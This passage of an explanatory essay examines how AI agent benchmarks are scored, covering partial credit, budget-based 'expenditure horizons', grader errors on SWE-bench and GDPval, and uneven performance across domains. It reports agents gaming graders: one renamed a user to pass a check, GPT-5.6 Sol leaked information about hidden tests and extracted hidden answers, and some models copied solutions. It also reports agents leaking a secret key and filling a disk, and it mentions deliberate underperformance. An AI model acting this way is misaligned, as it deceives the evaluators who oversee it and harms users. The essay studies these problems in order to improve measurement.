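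Some agents get past a checkpoint by changing the thing it checks. Another agent in the simulated company couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it renamed a different user to match. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. The benchmark's designers look for such loopholes by inspecting runs and having coding agents try to exploit the graders. They also look for checks so rigid that they reject a correct answer over a harmless difference in formatting.

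An agent can earn points by doing nothing. Suppose it has to move a meeting and notify the guests. A grader checks that the meeting has moved, that the guests have received a message, that other appointments are unchanged and that the meeting has the right title. The title was already right, so an idle agent passes the last two checks and scores 50%.

*Interlock* (2026) includes two rules that would correct this. The first removes any required change that was already in place at the start, here the title. The idle agent then passes one of three checks. The second makes some criteria essential:

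S = (share of remaining criteria met) × E,

where E is 1 if the agent met every essential criterion and 0 otherwise. If moving the meeting is essential, the idle agent's score falls to zero. An agent that moves the meeting but forgets to notify the guests still gets two-thirds.

None of these formulas subtracts points for damage. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a project to a code-sharing site but leaked a secret access key that was in one of the files. Another agent noticed that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. The benchmark covers such side effects in separate safety reports, not in the completion or partial scores.

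### Choosing a rule

A company that wants an agent to work unattended should still count only the tasks the agent completes on every run, because unfinished work has little value if nobody is there to continue it. A partial score could make an unusable agent look nearly ready.

If employees will take over when the agent stops, the company needs to know how much working time the agent saves. Weighting milestones by the time they take a human is a reasonable first estimate, but it ignores the time people spend checking the agent's work and finding out where it stopped. A trial in which employees finish the work would be better. If employees will supervise the agent throughout, the company can measure how much help the agent needs, as long as it records both the number and the length of interventions.

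Milestones are most useful for tracking progress on tasks still too hard to complete. *Beyond pass@1* recommends using the weighted share of subtasks completed as the main score when hardly any agent succeeds consistently. For dangerous tasks such as network attacks, evaluators should also report the furthest point any run reached, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Developers deciding what to fix can learn more from a rubric's individual items than from its total score.

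A bonus for finishing makes sense when a benchmark has to rank agents by a single number, but the size of the bonus depends on a judgement about how much completion matters. Publishing the completion rate and the share of points separately lets readers make that judgement themselves. All of these rules also assume that a task can be finished, but some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no definite end point.

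## Scoring open-ended tasks against the budget spent

Some tasks, such as making a program faster, have no finishing point. A program that takes 60 seconds might run in 50 after some work, and in 45 after more. A computer can time the program precisely, but the evaluator still has to decide how good a result must be and how large a budget the agent gets.

### From a measurement to a score

Raw results from different tasks aren't comparable, because one may be a running time in seconds and another an error rate. An evaluator can put them on a common scale by giving the starting solution a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. If x is the agent's result, x₀ the starting result and x₁ the reference result, then

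score = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀).

Suppose a program initially takes 100 seconds to run and an expert's version takes 40. An agent that cuts the running time to 70 seconds scores 0.5, and one that cuts it to 25 scores 1.25, because an agent can score above 1 by beating the expert.

The score also depends on how the evaluator measures improvement. Going from 100 to 70 seconds saves half as many seconds as the expert's version, but it makes the program only 1.4 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times for the expert's. An evaluator who cares about speedup ratios would take logarithms of the times first, and the same agent would then score 0.39.

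Time horizons are calculated from pass-or-fail results, so the evaluator has to set a passing threshold, such as the eight-hour human average on METR's RE-Bench problems. The result then records only whether the agent reached the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, an agent that scores 0.59 fails along with one that made no progress. In a post on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) points out that continuous scores can reveal a difference between two models with fewer runs than pass-or-fail results.

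Like all-or-nothing scoring of long tasks, a threshold can make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose an agent's scores average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It passes a threshold of 0.6 on about 31% of runs. If a new model raises the average to 0.72, the pass rate rises to 88%. The jump in RE-Bench pass rates from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could therefore reflect either a modest improvement in the underlying scores or a very large one.

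### Why the budget matters

Even an exact score means little without the budget spent to reach it. Suppose agent A scores 0.5 after one hour and then stops improving, while agent B scores 0.2 after one hour and 0.9 after ten. An evaluator would rank A higher with a one-hour budget and B higher with a ten-hour budget.

Agents and people have differed in much the same way. According to METR, agents did better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones, both on RE-Bench in 2024 and on PaperBench, the paper replication benchmark, in 2025. Those agents are long out of date. Opus 4.6 now usually matches the eight-hour human average on four RE-Bench problems, but this doesn't show whether people would pull ahead again if they had a week. Most benchmarks for AI research don't show this either, because they report no human baseline, or only one at eight or 40 hours.

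Working time is also a poor way to equalise budgets. In eight hours, an agent may run many experiments at once on expensive hardware, while a person tries one idea at a time on a single rented chip. Their costs could differ by thousands of dollars.

### The expenditure horizon

METR proposes comparing what people and agents achieve for the same total spending, including wages, tokens and computing time for experiments. The expenditure horizon is the sum at which both produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that sum, and the person is better value above it.

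On a chart with spending along the bottom and improvement up the side, METR draws the human results as a straight line, on which every further 1% costs the same. The agent's curve climbs faster at first and then flattens, until the human line catches up with it. If A(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, and a 1% gain costs c dollars of human work, the horizon is the value of x above zero at which

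A(x) = x / c.

An invented agent shows how this works when c is $2,500.

| Amount spent | Agent's gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $4,000 | 1.3% | 1.6% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. But a company that spent $3,000 on it would save nothing, since people would have achieved the same gain for the same price. The company should switch to people after spending $1,000 on the agent, because the next $1,000 would buy a gain of 0.2% from the agent but 0.4% from people. The first $1,000 spent on the agent produces a gain worth $2,000 of human work, so the company saves $1,000. METR thinks this cost saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

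The first $1,000 spent on an agent is good value, but METR suggests that new $1,000 runs would not keep matching it, because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and earlier runs will have found most of them. If that is right, an agent's horizon should be shorter on a program that other agents have already improved, but earlier human work should not affect it.

The measure stops working if agents' returns no longer fall faster than people's, because the two curves then never cross. METR notes that if this happened throughout the most advanced AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

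### What 1% costs people

METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Every entry runs on eight H100 chips, but contestants can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April note, METR (2026) explains that such a leaderboard is useful because its long history gives a rough idea of how much human effort went into it. By then, AI agents had set four of the recent records.

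To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They reported about 142 hours of work for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussions. Its estimates averaged ten hours per 1%, but they were too low overall for the six records covered in the interviews, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

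The two methods agree partly because METR used the first to correct the second. In the interviews, the work needed for each 1% speed-up also varied widely. One record took five hours for a 1.3% speed-up, and another took 16 hours for 0.3%, about 14 times as much work per 1%. Most of the time went on ideas that failed.

The reported hours don't include all the effort. One contributor estimated that he had spent about another 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these matter much less, since each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on all their records together.

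A straight line still describes recent progress reasonably well. Since January 2025, the speed-up per record and the estimated effort behind it have both stayed fairly steady, and no single record contributed more than 8%. Earlier gains cost far less, around $200 per 1%, because contributors mostly adopted techniques that other researchers had developed. The method would work badly on a problem where progress comes from occasional breakthroughs, because both curves would be hard to estimate.

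### What agents achieved for $10,000

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds to train. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. It could time its attempts as often as it liked, but METR told it to confirm promising ones over eight training runs.

The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. Training times vary slightly by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to keep one that happened to run fast. If someone times 650 equally fast programs once each, with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the one with the best time will look about 0.9% faster than it is. The best genuine gain in this study was about 1.5%, so an error of that size would be serious. Whenever an agent claimed a version as progress, METR therefore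 re-ran it at least 40 times.

The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates the human work on the whole speedrun at $250,000.

For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speed-up. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 therefore added about the same speed-up as going from $500 to $1,000, but cost eight times as much. A person working at a constant price per 1% of speed-up would eventually overtake any agent whose gains follow this pattern.

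Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their chips inefficiently. But cheaper experiments alone wouldn't have raised Opus 4.8's horizon much. People would need to spend $3,750 to get its total gain of 1.5%, so even if it had reached that gain for almost nothing, its horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,750. To get a horizon above $3,750, it would have had to find more improvements.

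Some of the measured gain also had little practical use. The speedrun's maintainer judged that he could accept changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one", but rejected a trick that froze part of the model when it was very close to the target. That trick suits this exact target and would be unlikely to help elsewhere. Counting only the acceptable changes, Opus 4.8's gain was about 0.9%, worth roughly $2,250 of human work, and GPT-5.5's was about 0.5%, worth roughly $1,250.

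### How much the horizon depends on the human price

Since the human price is so uncertain, METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with a lower and a higher one.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold difference in the price of human work changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR says the ranking is roughly preserved, but the two models swap places at the lowest price. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit for a run, so it presumably depends on extending the agent's curve beyond the data.

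METR expects the improvement at the crossing to be more stable than the horizon. This improvement is the horizon divided by the human price. For Opus 4.8, it is about 1.3% at the middle price and 1.4% at the highest, but only 0.12% at the lowest. The improvement therefore changes little with the price only if human work costs at least about as much as METR estimates, and the hours missing from the interviews suggest that it does.

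The study also covers only one project, with one run per model, so it can't show how much luck affected the ranking or whether the results apply to other research. In trial runs that started from a much older record, some models reproduced later improvements that they had apparently learned in training, and METR did not use those runs as evidence. METR found no sign that any model knew the records after number 78, but it doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on the speedrun itself.

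The study also did not include the newest systems, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, where the human contributors spent most of their time.

### Budgets behind ordinary success rates

Pass-or-fail tests have budgets too, usually a limit on tokens, time or tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command). Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a small test by the technology site VentureBeat. Four models each had three attempts at five bugs in a real software project, with at most 70 tool calls per attempt.

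| Model | Attempts passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 of 15 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 15 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 of 15 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 15 | $1 | $0.25 |

When VentureBeat raised the limit to 100 tool calls, Opus 5.5 passed ten attempts for about $33, matching the number Fable 5.2 had passed with a limit of 70. Opus's one extra pass in 15 attempts could easily be luck, so the test doesn't show that the higher limit helped. Cost per pass can also mislead. DeepSeek's was low, but three of its four passes were on a simple bug that every model fixed every time.

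A higher token limit only helps if the agent keeps working. METR designed its NanoGPT scaffold to push agents towards a large token limit because they often declared themselves finished without having tried very hard. The scaffold also let agents run experiments in parallel. METR informally observed that they spent their token budget about twice as fast, and seemed slightly more ambitious, than with an earlier version that had a quarter of the hardware. An evaluator who reports a token limit without describing the scaffold therefore leaves out something that affects how agents use the budget.

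Rising budgets could also distort the time horizon trend. Ord argues that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more, and the best agents become less competitive with people. If horizons and costs both triple each year, an agent's cost stays the same fraction of a person's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that this fraction has not risen. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost.

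The 3% figure is compatible with the poor returns on NanoGPT, because an agent on a pass-or-fail task can stop when it succeeds, while one on the speedrun has to keep finding improvements after it has used up the easy ones. The figure also means that evaluators could often spend much more on agents before the agents cost as much as people. If an agent is still making progress when it reaches its spending limit, its measured success rate understates what a company could get from it by paying more.

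The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By comparison, a $10,000 budget would have left only about $200 to $600 a day for the model in most of METR's NanoGPT runs, after paying for experiments. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers probably spread their spending over many tasks. Still, a run with a few dollars of tokens may be a poor guide to what the same model can do for researchers who spend this much.

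## Deciding whether a task was completed

Every score depends on a grader, meaning the test program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A grader can accept work that doesn't do the job or reject work that does. If an agent really completes a share s of its tasks, and the grader accepts a share a of bad work and rejects a share r of good work, then

measured success rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

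Suppose a grader accepts 20% of failed attempts (a) and rejects 10% of successful ones (r). An agent that completes 20% of its tasks then scores 34%, and one that completes 90% scores 83%. The grading errors shrink a real gap of 70 percentage points to 49.

### What a grader can see

Most coding benchmarks use automatic tests. SWE-bench takes its problems from issues (bug reports or requests) that a project's developers have already resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests for each problem. One set fails on the old code and passes once someone fixes the issue, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The agent has to pass both sets without seeing them. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they check only the behaviour that somebody wrote a test for.

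An expert can also judge whether code is readable or a report suits its audience. That takes much longer, and experts disagree. If it's hard to define what counts as finished, an evaluator can show experts an agent's work beside a person's, without labels, and ask which is better. The evaluator still won't know from this whether either piece is good enough to use.

A language model with a rubric can grade prose and code for a fraction of what an expert would cost. But it may miss anything the rubric leaves out, and it may share the weaknesses of the model it is grading.

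### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests on 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

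Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. Three of the four did what the issue asked, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a maintainer needed for the whole job. These defects were about as common in the submissions that failed the tests, so METR could learn little about the rest of the work from whether a submission passed.

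The study is too small to give a reliable acceptance rate, and both projects have unusually high standards. A reader of the LessWrong version, *METR Research Update*, objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want. METR suggests there is reason to expect a gap more generally, because developers train models partly on rewards that a program can calculate, which may make models better at passing tests than at the parts of the job that tests don't cover.

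METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) answers several of these objections. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

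METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and didn't tell them who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted on 34% of problems would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic grading. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

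Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the change didn't fix the problem or broke other code. METR also tried a more lenient rule, under which a change passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes passed under this rule, but the models' scores were still only about half as high as under automatic grading. Maintainers' pickiness about final details therefore can't explain most of the gap between their judgments and the automatic grades.

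The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the models, because human developers usually revise their work after feedback, whereas each model had one attempt. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. In the models' favor, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although every test-passing submission in the 2025 study would have needed tests added.

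METR also calculated time horizons under both graders, using SWE-bench's own estimates of task length.

| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

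GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'. The exact time horizons are uncertain because SWE-bench covers a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident only that automatic grading gives much longer horizons than the maintainers' grading. It also found weak evidence that scores rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly under the maintainers' grading, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that led the field at release.

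All five models are now old, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. But METR's main time horizons also come mostly from automatically graded tasks, so they probably overstate what agents can do when their work needs a colleague's approval.

### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

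In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue is a request to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

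In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem description left out. One original change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three, so models often fixed that one and still failed.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate.

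If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or problem details from memory. A pass on a flawed problem can therefore suggest that the model saw the answer in training.

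OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of those tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had both AI agents and software engineers examine them. The agents' review, which a researcher checked, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). The engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

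Some of these tasks instead had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The remaining broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, had overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong page, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found a similar share of tasks, 15% to 24%, unsolvable.

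No model could score 80.3% if all of those tasks were impossible, so the top model must have passed some of them, either by guessing what the tests checked for or by finding or remembering the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

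### Asking professionals which work is better

Much office work has no tests to pass. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare models' work with human experts' work. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and the work to be produced includes slide decks, spreadsheets, design files and videos.

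For 220 of the tasks, graders from the task's occupation received the original request with two or more unlabelled pieces of work and ranked the work. Each model did each task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model required at least about 2,000 hours of professional time.

When the benchmark launched in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on presentation, while GPT-5 was more accurate and better at following instructions.

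Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1890 points on it, ahead of GPT-5.5. Because the score is in points, not a percentage of comparisons with professionals, it doesn't show how far models have moved from 47.6%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often graders agree. A grade is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two grades H₁ and H₂ of the same piece of work,

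agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Human graders agreed 71% of the time by this measure, only 21 percentage points more than two people choosing by coin toss would. Agreement also depends on how good the model is, and it was highest for the weakest models. If a model loses nine comparisons out of ten and there are no ties, a grader who always picks the human's work without reading it will agree with an expert 90% of the time.

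With nearly 2,000 comparisons per model, random disagreements between graders mostly cancel out, but preferences the graders share still affect the overall score. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors and gave it other general advice on presentation, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Graders may also have recognised some of the models, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

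To reduce the cost, the researchers built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. Using this grader to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' could therefore bias the results, and running more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias. The grader also couldn't use the internet and handled sounds other than speech poorly, so the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks.

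A model can lose a comparison and still complete the task. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing work, about 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic, including 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version to the human's. In the remaining half or so, the expert found GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. A model that loses most comparisons may still produce usable work most of the time, so a win rate can't be read as a completion rate or put on the same chart as a SWE-bench score.

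### Passing without doing the task

A grade based only on the final result doesn't show how the agent got it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic scaffold.

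METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that difference would be about 20 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

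To see why the rules differ so much, suppose that an agent has s honest successes, f honest failures and c cheating runs on a task. Let q be the chance that it would have succeeded honestly on the runs where it cheated. The success rate we want is then

(s + qc) / (s + f + c).

Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the agent would have failed all of them if it hadn't cheated. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded on all of them, and leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded at the same rate as in its honest runs. With two honest successes, one honest failure and three cheating runs, these rules give success rates of 33%, 83% and 67%, respectively. If the agent cheats on all six runs, the first two rules give 0% and 100%, and the third gives no result because there are no runs left to count.

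METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the agent didn't do the work under the conditions set. This is the right rule for an employer who needs the work itself. But an agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly, and it gets no credit for that ability.

Excluding runs in which the agent cheated avoids guessing what it could have done honestly. METR did this in its 2025 study of open-source issues, where the agent sometimes found the human solution online. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the time horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

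Counting cheating as success is harder to justify, because exploiting a flaw to get the answer isn't the skill the task was meant to measure and doesn't show that the agent could work out the answer itself. Still, the agent did obtain the required score, and finding a hidden flaw can take real skill. Someone worried about an agent that pursues its goal by any available means might want to include that skill.

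METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours, and two of the figures are far beyond that. All three also depend on which runs METR identifies as cheating. It picks out suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Any cheating it misses counts as success, so even the strictest estimate could be too high. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the scaffold's instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result from the same model.

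METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

The opposite problem is an agent that deliberately does worse than it could. Its failed runs look like any other failures, and no rule for scoring cheating would correct for them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that its researchers have improved the automated monitors they use to catch both cheating and deliberate underperformance.

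## How performance varies across domains and kinds of work

An AI system can finish a programming task that would take a person a day and then fail at an office task that would take them ten minutes. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a system's performance is uneven relative to people's, so that it fails at things most people find easy while succeeding at much harder ones. Failing at tasks that people also find long and hard isn't enough to make a system jagged.

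Jaggedness can appear between domains, such as programming and office work. It can also appear between kinds of task within one domain. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them, though differences in task length may explain some of that gap. Jaggedness can even appear between tasks that look almost identical, as when an agent handles a request but fails once the customer rewords it.

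How uneven an AI system's performance looks depends on which humans it is compared with. METR times software engineers on software tasks and security specialists on security tasks. A software engineer compared with specialists in law, chemistry and accounting would look very uneven too. An AI system with a time horizon of ten hours in software and ten minutes in law may be no more uneven than many people, but an employer who wants it to replace both software engineers and lawyers still needs to know about the gap.

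### Where the term comes from

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of a "jagged technological frontier" in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants did a product development exercise with 18 small tasks. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company, in a case the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

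In the product exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. In the business case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

The two exercises seemed similarly difficult, so a consultant couldn't easily tell in advance where GPT-4 would help. But the experiment measured people working with AI, not AI alone, and some of the harm in the business case may have come from consultants trusting a fluent but wrong answer. The experiment also can't show how common tasks like the business case are, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and current models may well solve that case.

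### Time horizons outside software

Time horizons can be used to compare domains because human working time is a unit they all share. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks in areas including mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use, video, self-driving and simulated robots.

METR didn't time people on every task in these collections. It used whatever information about task length was available, such as estimates by the people who had built the benchmark. For some models it also had only an overall score, without results for individual tasks. An evaluator can still estimate a horizon in that case by assuming a slope for the success curve and looking for the horizon h at which the curve predicts the observed score S:

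S = average over tasks of 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

As before, t is a task's length and β is the slope. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take people four minutes and the other half take 64 minutes. The table shows the horizons for two different scores, each calculated with two slopes. One slope is 0.41, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's original fit, and the other is about twice as steep.

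| Overall score | Horizon if β = 0.41 | Horizon if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 17 hours | 3.7 hours |

The assumed slope hardly affects the estimated horizon when a model's success rate is 60%, but at 90% it changes the estimate by a factor of more than four, because the evaluator is extrapolating far beyond the longest task. Horizons estimated this way are therefore least reliable in the domains where models do best.

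The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of an hour or more on many of the reasoning and programming benchmarks, but only about two minutes on computer use. METR thought poor tools might partly explain the low computer-use figure. Across all the benchmarks, horizons differed by a factor of more than 100. The median time for horizons to double was about four months, and the range was 2.5 to 17 months. METR describes the trends as similar exponentials at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

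If time horizons in two domains have the same doubling time, a 100-fold gap between them corresponds to a fixed delay. The gap is 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the weaker domain is a little over two years behind. If the doubling times differ, the gap keeps changing. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 17 months grows by only about 60%.

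Video was a poor fit for this method. METR used the length of the video as the task length, but a question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few seconds of it. Models did only slightly worse on longer videos, and when the fitted curve is nearly flat, the estimated horizon can fall almost anywhere. For example, if a model answered 70% of questions correctly for ten-minute videos and 65% for hour-long ones, the curve would reach 50% at about 130 hours, which doesn't measure how much work the model can do.

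Computer use still seems to lag behind software. In *OSWorld 2.0*, whose median task takes a person 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks. If every task had the median length, the two slopes in the table would give horizons of about 10 and 30 minutes. The true figure could easily lie outside that range, since OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass every checkpoint and its tasks vary in length. Even so, both estimates are far below the 12 hours METR estimated for the older Opus 4.6 on software tasks.

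### How large a gap has to be

Small differences in time horizon between domains may come from measurement error. Different people provide the human completion times in different domains, so one domain's horizons could be too high by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler estimated for errors in human times, and another's too low by the same factor. Two domains with equal horizons would then appear to differ by a factor of 5.3. If they appeared to differ by a factor of 100, the true factor would still be at least about 19.

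Doubling times also depend on which tasks represent a domain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) allows a test of this within a single domain, because its old and new task collections cover much the same kinds of work. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks, and 59 times as long on the new ones. The doubling time since 2023 was also about a fifth shorter on the new tasks. A domain whose horizon appears to double every four months may therefore not be improving faster than one whose horizon appears to double every five and a half. The choice of tasks is much less likely to explain a difference between 2.5 and 17 months.

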